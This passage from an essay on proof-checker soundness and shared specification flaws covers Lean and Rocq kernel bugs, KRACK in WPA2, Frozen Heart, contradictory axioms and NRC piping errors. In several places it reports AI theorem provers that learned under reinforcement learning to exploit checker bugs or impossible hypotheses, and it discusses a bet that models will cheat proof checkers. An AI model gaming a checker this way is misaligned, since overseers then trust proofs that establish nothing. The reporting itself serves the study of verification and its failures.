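Paulson and Adams were probably both right, because Paulson was talking about mistakes he had watched honest people make, and Adams was thinking about people who wanted a false proof.

### Two flaws in Rocq

One security advisory for Rocq, credited to Tristan Stérin and the security researcher Jonathan Brossard, concerns recursive functions, which call themselves. Rocq has to make sure that these functions always finish. A proof is a function, so a function declared to return a proof of False would otherwise count as a proof of False even if it only called itself forever. According to VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover 8.20 before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Non-Terminating Fixpoint*, part of this check covered only functions calling themselves, not calls between different functions in a group, so it could accept functions that never finish.

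Another flaw involved universes, the levels into which Rocq sorts types so that no type can contain itself and cause a paradox. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-72714 rocq* (2026) records the flaw in the bug tracker of Fedora, a Linux distribution. The people who fix a kernel don't control when its users get the fix, and in this case Vladimir Vasilev opened the entry on 24 August and it closed six weeks later, on 6 October, after Fedora had packaged a corrected Rocq.

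### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

On 22 July 2026, Lean's developers released version 4.32.1 to fix a soundness bug in its official kernel. Patrick Hulin had found the bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. According to the release notes (Lean, 2026), an attacker could exploit it only with a malicious metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel. A metaprogram is code that runs while Lean is reading a file and that can build definitions and proofs automatically. A malicious one already had more direct ways to make Lean accept a bad proof.

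The developers therefore recommend a tool called comparator for checking proofs from people who might cheat. Comparator runs the untrusted code in an isolated environment, exports the finished proof as plain data, and uses a kernel to check that the proof establishes the statement the user wanted. Hulin's bug didn't affect comparator.

Three days later Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody has proved or disproved the conjecture in almost a century. Lean's kernel accepted Kumar's disproof, which had no gaps and no extra axioms.

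On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported the bug. According to a 1 August postmortem by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, excerpted in skybrian-links' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the developers pushed a fix one hour after the report. Joachim Breitner reviewed the fix and suggested improvements, and a corrected release, 4.32.2, followed.

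The error was in the kernel's handling of nested inductive types. An inductive type defines data by the ways to build it. For example, a natural number is either zero or the successor of another natural number. A type is nested if its definition uses it inside another type, as when a tree consists of a label and a list of smaller trees. The kernel generates an auxiliary type to handle the list of trees. If the original definition had a parameter that none of the type's contents mentioned, the parameter disappeared from the auxiliary type, and the kernel did not type-check whatever stood in its place.

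De Moura stressed that this was a programming error, not a flaw in Lean's logic. Lean's frontend, which reads ordinary source code, performs the check that the kernel was missing, so a user could trigger the bug only by sending a definition straight to the kernel with a metaprogram. A user was very unlikely to do this by accident.

Kumar's proof had also passed nanoda, a separate Lean kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. This surprised people, because nanoda did check the place that the official kernel missed. But the version used was a week old and had an unrelated bug that left a type name unverified in one kind of expression. Jeremy Chen had reported that bug, and a fix had gone in, a week before anyone reported the one in the official kernel. The proof exploited both bugs, because the part that the official kernel never checked was an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted.

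Kumar thinks it was a coincidence that both bugs surfaced in the same month, though he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner hypothesized that they surfaced together because models strong enough to find them had just become available. The rest of the summer fits his hypothesis fairly well.

Mario Carneiro wrote Lean4lean, a kernel in Lean, and ported its treatment of inductive types from the official kernel, so it had the same bug.

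Lean 4.33.0, released on 10 August, brought twelve kernel changes. The release notes list five of them as soundness fixes, including the two from July, and one more as a possible soundness issue. Two of the five soundness bugs affected even users of comparator, unless they also ran an external checker such as nanoda. More fixes came in 4.33.1 on 21 August. The table lists the bugs whose discovery or effect on other checkers is best documented.

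| Release (2026) | Flaw | How it came to light | Other checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1, 22 July | Kernel bug open to code in the same process | Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Comparator unaffected |
| 4.32.2, 28 July | Missing check in nested inductive types | Kumar's Collatz "disproof", made with AI assistance | lean4lean had the same bug; an older nanoda accepted the proof because of a different one |
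| 4.33.1, 21 August | Faulty test of whether a term is a proposition | OpenAI's internal models generated an exploit | nanoda accepted the false proof; lean4lean believed unaffected |
| 4.33.1, 21 August | Result of a comparison could depend on earlier comparisons | Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, with internal models | nanoda rejected both known exploits |
| 4.33.1, 21 August | Memory corruption in the software that runs the kernel | No finder named | nanoda unaffected |

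### Did the independent kernels help?

In March 2026, de Moura argued for checking proofs with several independent kernels, so that a false proof would have to get past all of them. Four months later, two kernels accepted the same false proof. In *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, an advisory to a security mailing list, Brossard (2026) concluded from this that a second checker had not been enough to protect against the flaw.

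In his postmortem a day earlier, De Moura had instead concluded that independent checking still works. The Collatz proof needed a different bug in each of two programs, and anyone with the current version of nanoda would have caught it. He added that users who rely on two kernels have to keep both up to date.

He seems right about July, but his condition is awkward for accreditation because an authority has good reason to approve a fixed release, as with SMT solvers. If an authority had approved the early-July versions of both kernels, its two accredited checkers would both have accepted a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, even though different people wrote them in different languages.

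The August release contains a harder case for his argument. The kernel sometimes has to determine whether a term is a proposition. When it couldn't, it treated the term as a non-proposition instead of rejecting it, which made it possible to prove False. According to the 4.33.1 release notes, nanoda also accepted the false proof. The developers believe lean4lean doesn't have the bug, which suggests that this time the official kernel and nanoda had the same bug.

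In July, lean4lean shared the official kernel's error and an up-to-date nanoda didn't, but in August the reverse was apparently true. Someone choosing a second kernel by its ancestry would have picked nanoda, and so would apparently have missed the August error. A user who required current versions of all three to agree would probably have rejected both false proofs. The discussion of software monocultures covers the probabilities that determine how much protection to expect from agreement between checkers in general.

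Running three Lean kernels doesn't take long. Lean's main mathematical library, Mathlib, is a demanding test, and according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"*, the official kernel checks it in 33.7 minutes, nanoda in 16.0 and lean4lean in 40.3. Running them one after another would take an hour and a half.

The Lean Kernel Arena is a public site where anyone can submit a kernel to be tested on a shared collection of valid and invalid proofs. Breitner (2026) reported in the Lean community's chat that it had five checkers in February 2026, three of them serious and complete. A later listing has at least 17 entries, written in languages from Haskell to TeX. On one group of 150 tests, the official kernel passed all 150, nanoda passed 148 and lean4lean passed 143. These tests are useful, but people can only write tests for errors they have thought of.

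The number of entries also overstates how many independent kernels there are. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* states that lean4lean comes directly from the official C++ kernel, probably shares some of its bugs, and is "not really an independent implementation". Lean's slides from June 2026 nonetheless list it among the available kernels and describe the Arena as hosting independent implementations. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* describes another entry as an experimental copy of nanoda with one shortcut added. If an authority required only that any three kernels agree, a vendor could use the official kernel, lean4lean and any convenient third kernel.

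### Flaws outside the kernel

A kernel is a program, so its results also depend on the software that runs it. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (Gopinathan, kirancodes.me, April 2026) describes an experiment on a version of the zlib compression library that AI agents had written in Lean. The agents had also proved that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. Gopinathan told Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to look for bugs in the code, after removing the proofs and documentation so that Claude wouldn't know the code was verified and give up early.

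After more than 105 million fuzzing runs, Claude had found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find a way to crash the part that reads archive files, which nobody had verified. It also found a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the C++ code that supports every running Lean program. A buffer overflow makes a program write past the end of its allotted memory. This one occurred when a program asked for an extremely large block of memory and the runtime's calculation of the size wrapped round to a small number. Every version of Lean 4 up to then had the fault.

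Gopinathan didn't claim that this overflow could yield a false theorem, but a different runtime flaw could. An attacker could have extended the memory corruption it caused into a proof of False in the official kernel, on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. One of the fixes in 4.33.1 prevents this corruption. Nanoda was safe because it doesn't use the Lean runtime.

The same release replaced the old version of GMP, a library for arithmetic on very large numbers, that Lean's portable Linux releases had been using. Known bugs in older versions of GMP could make Lean accept incorrect results in rare cases. Two kernels that both relied on GMP could have made the same arithmetic error even if the rest of their code was different, so only a kernel that did large-number arithmetic another way would have caught it.

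Trail of Bits found a problem in another part of Lean while using GPT-5.6 to test a new code review method. Lean lets users prove some claims by running compiled code instead of having the kernel check each step, which is faster but adds the compiler to the trusted base. The compiled code for a function that extracts part of a string gave different answers from the function's logical definition on certain extreme inputs. Trail of Bits used that contradiction to derive a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem a few lines long. All stable versions up to 4.33.1 had the bug. A Lean developer proposed a fix for the underlying memory problem about 90 minutes after the report, and the remaining mismatch took five days to fix.

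Lean has a command that lists the axioms a proof depends on, and for the false proof of Fermat's theorem it listed an extra entry for the compiler. An authority could easily defend against this kind of proof by refusing any that has that entry. But the command would then be part of the trusted base, and such commands have had bugs. Rocq's equivalent could fail to report that a definition was built with universe checking switched off, according to VulnCheck's *Coq and Rocq Prover Print Assumptions Omits Unsafe Universe Checking*.

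The way a prover displays statements can also mislead. In the 2012 discussion, Schmalz pointed out that nothing prevented an Isabelle user from configuring the system to read "False" as "True". Adams noted that exporting a proof to a second prover won't reveal the problem if both display statements in the same ambiguous way.

### Bugs met by accident and bugs searched for

Almost all of these flaws are very unlikely to affect honest work but fairly easy to exploit deliberately. Mathematicians don't write metaprograms that send malformed definitions to the kernel. Paulson's 2012 remark may well still be true of ordinary users. None of the 2026 reports identifies a serious published theorem that depended on a kernel bug.

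But AI models now do a lot of the searching for bugs, sometimes without being asked to. In 2025 a theorem-proving model came to rely on a bug in the checking after being trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for every proof the checker accepts. Brossard quotes de Moura as saying of the Collatz case, "This is going to keep happening."

In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a LessWrong post, Max, who works in formal methods and security, bets $256 that within a year somebody will post a flawed AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator, and that nobody will discover the flaw for at least 48 hours even though at least two experienced Lean programmers examine the proof. The flaw could be a bug or a subtly wrong statement of the theorem. He expects this because reinforcement learning regularly produces models that cheat, and proof checking is an attractive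 place to apply it. He adds that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its researchers searched for the bugs they reported or whether some turned up because a model was cheating in training.

Thomas, who reviews Lean metaprograms at the Mathlib Initiative, bets against him. He too expects more soundness bugs and more cheating models, but he argues that a false proof has to get past inspection as well as the kernel. Comparator leaves investigators with a plain data file that can't run code, and they can examine it in as many ways as they like. In the Collatz case, writing the malformed definition out as ordinary source code and reading it back in produced an error before the kernel was involved. Everyone who reviewed that proof, including Claude, could tell that it was a cheat.

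Thomas's argument is persuasive for famous conjectures but seems weaker for certificates. A disproof of the Collatz conjecture would make every expert suspicious, and dozens of people would examine it for fun. A proof that a robot controller respects its speed limit is the result everyone hoped for, and it may be one of a thousand that arrived that week. If the kernel accepts it, it is unclear who would write it out and read it back in. An authority could automate such checks, but it would have to know in advance which ones to run.

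Brossard's advisory is unusual in treating the Lean bug as a certification problem. He argues that the bug would undermine any evidence produced with Lean under the Common Criteria, the international standard for security products, or under aircraft and car software standards, until someone rechecked it with a corrected kernel. He gives no example of a certificate that relied on Lean. His warning is probably too strong for proofs written in the ordinary way, since they couldn't have relied on the bug, but a certifier would have to recheck the proofs to know which ones those were.

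He also found the Lean project poorly prepared for security reports. It had no published security policy and no private channel for reporting flaws, so reporting the bug also made it public. He wrote in his own advisory of 2 August that no stable release contained the fix, although Lean's release notes, dated 28 July, list it in stable version 4.32.2. If certificates had depended on Lean, some holders would have been following wrong instructions.

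### Smaller kernels and verified checkers

Paulson responded to the Collatz case in a post on the blog Machine Logic, *Why is it all in the kernel?* He said he wasn't writing to gloat, since people had found soundness bugs in Isabelle too and might find a monstrous one tomorrow. He objected to how much Lean puts in its kernel, which contains complicated machinery for inductive types and recursive functions. HOL Light's kernel, about 500 lines by Adams's count, has no such machinery. HOL Light constructs inductive types outside the kernel from simpler principles, so if that construction has a bug, the kernel rejects the result and the user sees an error message.

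This is a strong argument for an authority choosing a checker from scratch, since the July bug was in the kind of code that HOL Light keeps out of its kernel. But people aren't choosing from scratch, because Mathlib, the AI provers and the recent results are in Lean. Lean's users also want proofs that double as programs the kernel can run, which is partly why the kernel is so large. A small kernel also needs protection from the language around it. Adams claimed in 2012 that he could prove False in HOL Light in about five lines, without leaving a trace, by bypassing the kernel.

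Breitner is working on a compromise called lean-inductive-models. It translates Lean's inductive types into simpler forms that are easier to check, so users no longer have to trust the complicated machinery. It rejected both exploits that OpenAI's agent had built on the comparison bug.

The other approach is to prove that the checker is correct. Kumar is a co-author of Candle, a verified implementation of HOL Light, and he used the Collatz stunt to help launch a company that relies on Candle. He had a commercial interest in discrediting Lean, but the bug was real and his product is a reasonable response to it. Candle checks proofs in HOL Light's logic, so it can't use Lean's library without a translation, which would also need checking.

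Lean4lean is the corresponding project for Lean. Carneiro and others are proving it correct in Lean, but inductive types, where the July bug was, are among the last parts they still have to formalize. Calling lean4lean a verified checker at that point would have been misleading, because the proof didn't yet cover the faulty code.

Lean itself would check a finished soundness proof, so a bug in Lean could hide a mistake in the proof, although a bug is unlikely to do this by accident. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Lean cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, so a full soundness proof has to assume something stronger than Lean's own axioms.

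A more practical obstacle is that somebody has to write down which proofs a checker should accept before it can be proved correct. Thomas complains that Lean's logic is still defined implicitly by "whatever the kernel accepts", and by that definition the kernel could never be wrong. If several verified checkers follow the specification that replaces this definition, they will share any mistake in it.

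## A flawed specification shared by many systems: WPA2 and zero-knowledge proofs

A sound proof checker can't catch a failure that the theorem leaves out. This happened with WPA2, a protocol that protects Wi-Fi networks worldwide. In 2005 researchers proved that the central part of WPA2 was secure. Their proof was correct, but in 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven showed that an attacker within radio range could read traffic that WPA2 was supposed to keep private.

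### What the 2005 proof covered

When a phone joins a protected network, the phone and the router already share a secret, usually derived from the network's password. They exchange four messages, called the 4-way handshake. Each device sends the other a fresh random number and combines the two numbers with the secret to calculate a new session key. The remaining messages confirm that both devices have the same key. The devices then install the key, meaning they start encrypting with it.

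*A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He, Sundararajan and colleagues, 2005) gives a separate proof for each part of the protocol, including the handshake. According to Vanhoef's 2017 white paper, *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, the handshake theorems state that the session key stays private and that each device has confirmed the other's identity.

Other researchers had proved that WPA2's main encryption method, which numbers every packet of data, was secure as long as a device never used the same number twice with the same key. The key and the packet number together determine a string of secret digits that the device adds to the message. Suppose a message digit is 4 and the secret digit is 7. The device adds them to get 11, drops the tens digit and sends 1. If it uses the same secret digit for a message digit of 9, it sends 6. An eavesdropper who correctly guesses the 4 can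 work out the 7 and then the 9. Such guesses are often possible because much network traffic is predictable. Real devices use bits instead of decimal digits, but the problem is the same.

Installing a key resets the packet counter to its starting value, which is harmless the first time. But messages can get lost, so a router that receives no final confirmation resends the third handshake message. A phone that receives this message twice installs the same key twice, and its packet numbers repeat. An attacker can cause this deliberately, and it can also happen by accident on a noisy connection.

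The handshake proof guaranteed a secret key, and the encryption proof guaranteed private messages as long as no packet number repeated. Nobody had proved that the handshake would prevent repeats. In the notation used for certificates, P was incomplete because it required the key to stay secret but didn't require devices to install it only once.

M was also too simple. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) identifies three simplifications in the 2005 model, any one of which would have hidden the flaw. The model didn't consider the properties of the encryption layer. It left out all of the protocol's counters except the one for the group key, which encrypts messages sent to every device on the network at once, and it assumed that this counter could only go up, which isn't true of devices that follow the standard. Finally, it treated the handshake as a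 straight sequence of steps, which left out the repetitions that reset a counter.

The flaw came partly from the standard itself. Its original text described how a device should process certain handshake messages but not when. A later amendment filled this gap with a detailed description that effectively wrote the flaw into the standard, because it has a device accept the repeated third message even after installing the key.

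Vanhoef discovered the problem by chance, more than a decade after the 2005 proof, while rereading the Wi-Fi code of the OpenBSD operating system. He wondered what would happen if the function that installs a key ran twice, a question that rechecking the proof would never have raised.

### Devices that followed the standard

CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of security flaws, warned that any correct implementation of WPA2 was probably affected. Its *Wi-Fi Protected Access (WPA) handshake traffic can be manipulated to induce nonce* (2017) lists more than 80 vendors as affected, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and makers of light bulbs, loudspeakers and shop printers. The "affected" label is coarse. Technicolor has it, for example, although it stated that none of its gateways or modems was vulnerable in practice when acting as an ordinary access point.

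Many companies wrote their own code but ended up with the same weakness because they were all working from the same standard. Some products avoided the main form of the weakness by departing from that standard. Vanhoef found that Windows and iOS were protected because they refused the repeated third message, which violated the standard. They were still vulnerable to a related weakness in how devices receive keys for group messages. MikroTik, a maker of network equipment, reported that its proprietary protocol was safe because it doesn't directly follow the standard's key exchange.

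The standard suggested clearing the key from memory after installing it. This sensible-looking step made things worse on some versions of Linux and Android, because when the software had to install the key again, it installed a string of zeros.

A strict conformance test could therefore have failed Windows and iOS for the behaviour that protected them. An authority that accredits a specification should be wary of taking the number of companies that have implemented it as evidence that it is right, since eighty teams may have read the text while mostly trying to follow it.

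The weakness affected many devices, but the practical danger was limited. An attacker had to be near the network, the attack didn't reveal the network's password, and encrypted websites often still protected users' data. The Wi-Fi Alliance, the trade body that certifies Wi-Fi products, said there was no evidence that anyone had used the weakness maliciously.

### Three years of corrections

Vanhoef began notifying the vendors whose products he had tested around 14 July 2017. He became convinced that the flaw was in the protocol, rather than in the individual products, only after talking to them. CERT/CC sent a broad notification on 28 August, and the details became public on 16 October. Vanhoef had allowed OpenBSD to quietly release a fix at the end of August, but later regretted it because someone could have worked out the flaw from the fix. Shared flaws are generally difficult to disclose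 safely because every additional vendor needs a warning and could also leak the details.

A corrected device could still communicate with an uncorrected one, so nobody had to replace all Wi-Fi equipment at once. But according to Duo's *New KRACK attacks appear*, each vendor needed its own patch, and some patches were incomplete.

Wi-Fi Alliance's *Security Update October 2017* (2017) announced that certification laboratories now had to test for the vulnerability and that members could download a tool to detect it. The announcement does not mention withdrawing existing certificates. It refers to vulnerabilities in "some Wi-Fi devices", while CERT/CC placed them in the standard itself. The Alliance's wording makes the problem sound like one for manufacturers and leaves the certified protocol's reputation largely intact. A longer notice, Wi-Fi Alliance's *セキュリティ最新情報* (2017), adds that the industry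 was still considering whether the standard needed to be clearer.

IEEE, the engineering association that publishes the standard, did revise it. According to Vanhoef, quoted in PortSwigger's *Paper over the KRACKs*, the official defence was that a device shouldn't reinstall a key already in use. In *Release the Kraken*, Vanhoef and Piessens (2018) showed that the revised standard was still vulnerable because this rule didn't stop an older group key from being reinstalled after a newer one had replaced it. They also found flaws in vendors' patches, concluded that the problem was harder to prevent than they had expected, and called for a formal model of the standard.

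IEEE added new countermeasures to its draft, still without a proof that they worked. Cremers and two colleagues supplied one in 2020 using Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on protocols and for proofs that there are none. Their model included repeated messages, key installation and a power-saving mode, and let the attacker exploit repeated packet numbers. When they left out the countermeasures, the known attacks worked in the model, as they should. The Signal proofs passed the same kind of test, since they failed on old, flawed versions. With two countermeasures included, Cremers and colleagues proved that the keys stay secret and that each device authenticates the other.

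The analysis needed about 70 intermediate and final results. A computer proved nearly all of them in around two hours, spending most of that time on two results about not reusing packet numbers, a subject the 2005 proof had left out. People who build formal models tend to simplify what is hard to analyse, so an authority should probably be more suspicious of what a model omits than of what it includes.

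The new proof by Cremers and colleagues does not settle whether a device receiving group messages could still be made to reinstall a group key. The model also excludes errors in individual products, such as Kr00k, which made some Wi-Fi chips continue to send data after a device had disconnected.

### Frozen Heart

Zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a claim without revealing the data behind it, had a similar problem. In many of them, the prover commits to some values, the verifier replies with a random challenge, and the prover can reliably answer only if the claim is true. On a blockchain there is often nobody to send a challenge, so the prover uses the Fiat–Shamir transformation, which calculates the challenge by putting the values through a hash function that turns any input into an unpredictable number. This is safe only if the hash covers everything the prover could otherwise change afterwards,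 including the claim.

Suppose a payment system hides the amounts people send but requires a proof that each amount is between 0 and 1,000,000. A public value, V, represents the hidden amount. If the hash that produces the challenge includes V, changing V changes the challenge, and the prover has to start again. If the hash leaves V out, a dishonest prover can fix the challenge first and then look for a V that fits it, even if V represents a negative amount. The equations all hold, so the verifier accepts the proof.

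In 2022 Trail of Bits named a set of errors of this kind Frozen Heart, after its researchers had found them in software from several separate teams. For Bulletproofs, a well-known proof system, the error came from the original academic paper, which recommended a hash that left out necessary values. Teams that followed the recommendation built insecure systems. The paper was later corrected.

Independent teams couldn't easily have found this error by testing their programs against each other. Two programs that both leave V out calculate the same challenge, so each accepts the other's proofs. A third program that included V would have disagreed with both and looked like the faulty one. Agreement between programs written from the same flawed text is much weaker evidence than the useful evidence we get when two SMT solvers return the same answer.

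The repair is also more awkward than it was for WPA2. Including V changes every challenge, so a corrected verifier rejects old proofs, even those made honestly. Provers and verifiers have to switch together, and somebody has to decide what to do about proofs already accepted.

### Axioms that contradict each other

An axiom is a statement that a proof checker accepts without proof, and an authority might well supply its accredited world model as a file of axioms. If those axioms contradict each other, the checker will let every system through, whereas a missing condition lets through only some unsafe ones.

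Suppose two teams contribute to such a file for robot arms. One team writes that the reading r of a speed sensor is never negative, because the sensor ignores direction:

r(t) ≥ 0 for every time t

The other team is describing what happens when an arm starts up. The sensor sends the code −1 before it has any data, so they write:

r(0) = −1

Each axiom looks reasonable by itself, but together they imply −1 ≥ 0, because setting t = 0 in the first gives r(0) ≥ 0. For any arm whose tip has velocity v, multiplying both sides of −1 ≥ 0 by |v|, which can't be negative, gives −|v| ≥ 0. So |v| ≤ 0, and therefore |v| ≤ 0.25.

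This is a valid proof that the arm meets its speed limit, but it never mentions the controller. Every other "safety theorem" follows from the same two axioms, just as anything follows from a proof of 0 = 1. This time the kernel has worked correctly, and even a fully independent second kernel would accept the proof. A command that lists the axioms behind a proof would show only the two approved ones, so an inspector looking for unauthorized assumptions would find none.

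Something similar happened in a test set for AI provers that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released with its model DeepSeek-Prover-V2. Rute (2025) started an online discussion of the set among Lean users, *ProverBench*, in which Alex Meiburg found that roughly a third of the set used axioms, often incorrectly. One problem concerned a linear function T that turns a pair of whole numbers into a whole number. Given T(1, 0) = 3 and T(0, 1) = −5, the prover had to show that T(x, y) = 3x − 5y.

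The formal version declared T as a variable and stated the two facts as axioms, which in Lean made them claims about every function of T's type. For the function that always returns 0, the first axiom becomes 0 = 3. Eric Wieser, another participant, used this to prove False in one line.

Another user asked why the facts weren't hypotheses of the theorem, as in "if T(1, 0) = 3 and T(0, 1) = −5, then ...". This would be a large improvement for a shared specification, because an impossible hypothesis affects only the theorems that contain it, while a false axiom can support a bad proof of any theorem that has access to it.

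Even one impossible hypothesis can make a result worthless, as happened with a problem in miniF2F, an older test set of mathematics problems. In the problem, the fourth root of 11 raised to the power 3x − 3 equals 1/5, and the task is to prove that the same root raised to the power 6x + 2 equals 121/25. Somebody wrote the fourth root as 11 to the power 1/4, but Lean treated 1/4 as whole-number division, which drops the remainder and gives 0. Since 11⁰ is 1, and 1 to any power is 1, the hypothesis became 1 = 1/5. No x satisfies this, so the theorem was true whatever its conclusion.

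Thomas Zhu, who reported the error, said that the teams behind DeepSeek's model and a rival, Kimina Prover, had both missed it. Kimina Prover failed to solve the problem, but DeepSeek's model solved it by showing that the hypothesis was false. Zhu thought DeepSeek's model might have learned to recognize and exploit such mistakes during reinforcement learning. Nobody in the discussion demonstrated that, but the scoring did reward the model that used the flaw.

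Some wrong statements are less dangerous because they can't be proved. A ProverBench problem about dividing by prime numbers did not account for the prime 2, which made the theorem false. A sound checker won't accept a proof of it, so the error mostly wastes people's time. Similarly, developers tend to complain when a specification is too strict for them to meet. They have less reason to complain about one that is too weak or contradictory, because it makes proofs easier.

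An authority could look for contradictions by asking an AI prover to derive False from the axioms alone. A derivation would prove that the axioms contradict each other, but a failure would show only that the prover hadn't found a contradiction. It would be better to require an example that satisfies all the axioms, such as a complete description of one arm and its sensor. No such example exists for the two sensor axioms, so anyone who tried to write one would soon discover the conflict. Even a valid example would show only that the axioms are consistent, not that they describe real arms.

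Corrections also have to reach the copies people use. Harmonic, another company working on AI provers, had already fixed the fourth-root problem in its own version of miniF2F. According to Rute, people avoided that version because Harmonic had changed the split between training and test problems. A member of the Kimina team thought their copy included all of Harmonic's fixes, but it still contained the error. The team accepted a correction from Zhu the same day.

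### Errors around a proof

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports related errors in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that coordinate work or data across several computers. Code review and testing found no errors in the protocols that the developers had proved correct, but did find bugs that could crash a server or give users wrong results.

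Most of these bugs came from wrong assumptions about the unverified code that connects the proven part to the network, the disk and the rest of the computer. For example, a proof may assume that data is safely on the disk once a function returns, when the operating system is still holding it in temporary memory. If the power then fails, the data is lost even though the theorem is still true. Others were in the specifications and the verification tools.

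Three research systems are too few to estimate how often verified software fails, but the pattern is still informative. Gopinathan's 2026 experiment on a compression library fits it, since both bugs lay outside the verified code. Proofs seem to remove many of the errors they cover, so testing should concentrate on the places where a proof's assumptions meet unverified code, particularly if many certificates rely on the same assumption, such as one about a disk.

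### How a written standard loses legal force

Once people know a standard is flawed, someone needs the power to stop companies from using it as evidence of safety. The European Union has a procedure for this. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards organisation writes at the request of the European Commission. Once the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's *Official Journal*, products that meet the standard get a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities presume they also meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Accrediting a specification for AI systems would involve something similar.

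Under Article 11 of EU Regulation 1025/2012, a member state or the European Parliament can object that a harmonised standard doesn't fully satisfy the requirements it is meant to cover, and must explain the objection in detail. The Commission consults a committee or other experts, then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference to the standard. The standard remains available after its reference is withdrawn, and a manufacturer may still follow it. But following it no longer creates a presumption that the product meets the law, so the manufacturer has to show this in some other way.

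The Commission restricted the presumption of conformity for EN 474-1, a safety standard for earth-moving machinery such as excavators, after an objection to the clause on how much of the surrounding area the driver must be able to see. It listed the standard with a warning that this clause gives no presumption of conformity, and left the presumption in place for the rest. An authority could treat a formal specification the same way if its parts were separate enough. It could not do this with contradictory axioms, because any theorem proved from the whole file might depend on the contradiction.

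Withdrawing a reference doesn't automatically make existing products illegal or cancel certificates inspection bodies have already issued. A manufacturer that keeps making such a product has to consider whether the design still meets the underlying legal requirements. National authorities can order a correction or recall only if they have grounds to believe that the product itself breaks the law or is dangerous.

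This seems reasonable for excavators, because the decision does not make their blind spots any larger. It is less suitable for a security specification, because once the flaw is published, attackers know what to look for in every uncorrected product.

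## Errors in nuclear safety models: five reactors in 1979, eleven in 2012

When a regulator learns of an error in a nuclear safety model, it has to decide whether the affected plants may run while engineers find out how serious the error is. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, made opposite decisions in two such cases. In March 1979 it ordered five reactors to shut down because a computer program could underestimate earthquake loads on their pipes. In February 2012 it let eleven reactors keep running after learning that the model behind their safety calculations might underestimate how hot their fuel could get in an accident.

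The 1979 and 2012 errors are the closest precedents for a flawed world model shared by many certificates. Nobody can test a reactor by breaking its main cooling pipe, so the NRC licenses it partly on calculations of what would happen if the pipe broke. A program can do those calculations exactly as its programmers intended and still be wrong about the plant, just as the model that left out gravity was wrong about the robot arm.

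### Loads that don't peak together

An earthquake shakes a plant horizontally and vertically at the same time, and either motion can push a pipe support in either direction. Engineers often use a method that gives the largest load from each motion but not when it occurs. Suppose the horizontal motion puts a load of +100 on a support and the vertical motion puts −80 on it, where the minus sign means the opposite direction.

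The engineering firm Stone & Webster had designed piping for all five plants with a program called PIPESTRESS, which added such loads with their signs and so would have given this support a total of 100 − 80 = 20. That total is correct only if both loads peak at the same instant and in opposite directions. In an earthquake, the horizontal load may peak half a second before the vertical one, and the support must then carry close to 100. Both motions also swing back and forth, so at another moment the two loads may push the same way and reach 180.

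One safe method is to ignore the signs, add the two loads and design for 180. Newer programs mostly used the square root of the sum of the squares, which allows for the peaks rarely coinciding. Here it gives √(100² + 80²), or about 128. A support that can carry 60 passes if the load is calculated as 20, but a load of 128 is more than twice its capacity.

The size of the error varied from pipe to pipe. With loads of 100 and −100, PIPESTRESS would have calculated a combined load of zero, while the newer method gives 141. With loads of 100 and 80 in the same direction, PIPESTRESS would have given 180, which is more cautious than the newer method's result. Multiplying all the old results by a single safety factor therefore could not correct them. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 79-06, Stress Analysis of Safety-Related Piping* (1979), adding loads with their signs is acceptable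 only in a far more complex analysis that tracks them over time.

### The overweight valves

An unrelated mistake led to the discovery of the error. Drawings from the manufacturer Velan gave the wrong weight for some valves in the safety injection system at Beaver Valley 1, a reactor in Pennsylvania. This system pumps water into the reactor if it loses its coolant. Stone & Webster was modifying the system anyway, and when it recalculated the stresses with a newer program, NUPIPE, some came out much higher than before.

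A chronology the NRC (1979) sent to Congress shows how long it took to understand the cause. On 26 October 1978 the plant's owner, Duquesne Light, reported excessive stress and blamed hand calculations. Two weeks later it said that this report was wrong and that the pipes were acceptable. On 6 December it mentioned that the two programs summed forces differently, but concluded that the old method was acceptable for a plant of that age. It considered the matter closed after adding one snubber (a shock absorber for pipes) and redesigning one support.

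An NRC inspector wasn't satisfied, and had already asked in the first days of November what assurance there was that the error was limited to those pipes, that system or that plant. The inspector telephoned the site on four consecutive working days around the start of December, and by 22 December NRC specialists agreed that there might be a problem. The case then stalled between two NRC offices because nobody had formally transferred it. On 1 March the NRC asked to see a computer run, but Stone & Webster had a policy against sending out proprietary data, so everyone had to wait for a meeting.

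At that meeting, on 8 March 1979, the NRC's staff still assumed that both programs were sound and that someone had entered wrong data. They then learned that PIPESTRESS added loads with their signs. Finding this cause had taken more than five months from the first discrepancy, and the shutdown orders followed five days later. If two accredited checkers disagree, an authority should probably treat this as a possible flaw in one of them from the first day, since the people involved will usually have a more comfortable explanation.

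Over the next few days, NRC staff went to Stone & Webster's offices in Boston, where the firm dedicated its computer to recalculating the stresses in the Beaver Valley pipes. They had expected problems only in the supports, but early results showed that some pipes also exceeded the allowable stress.

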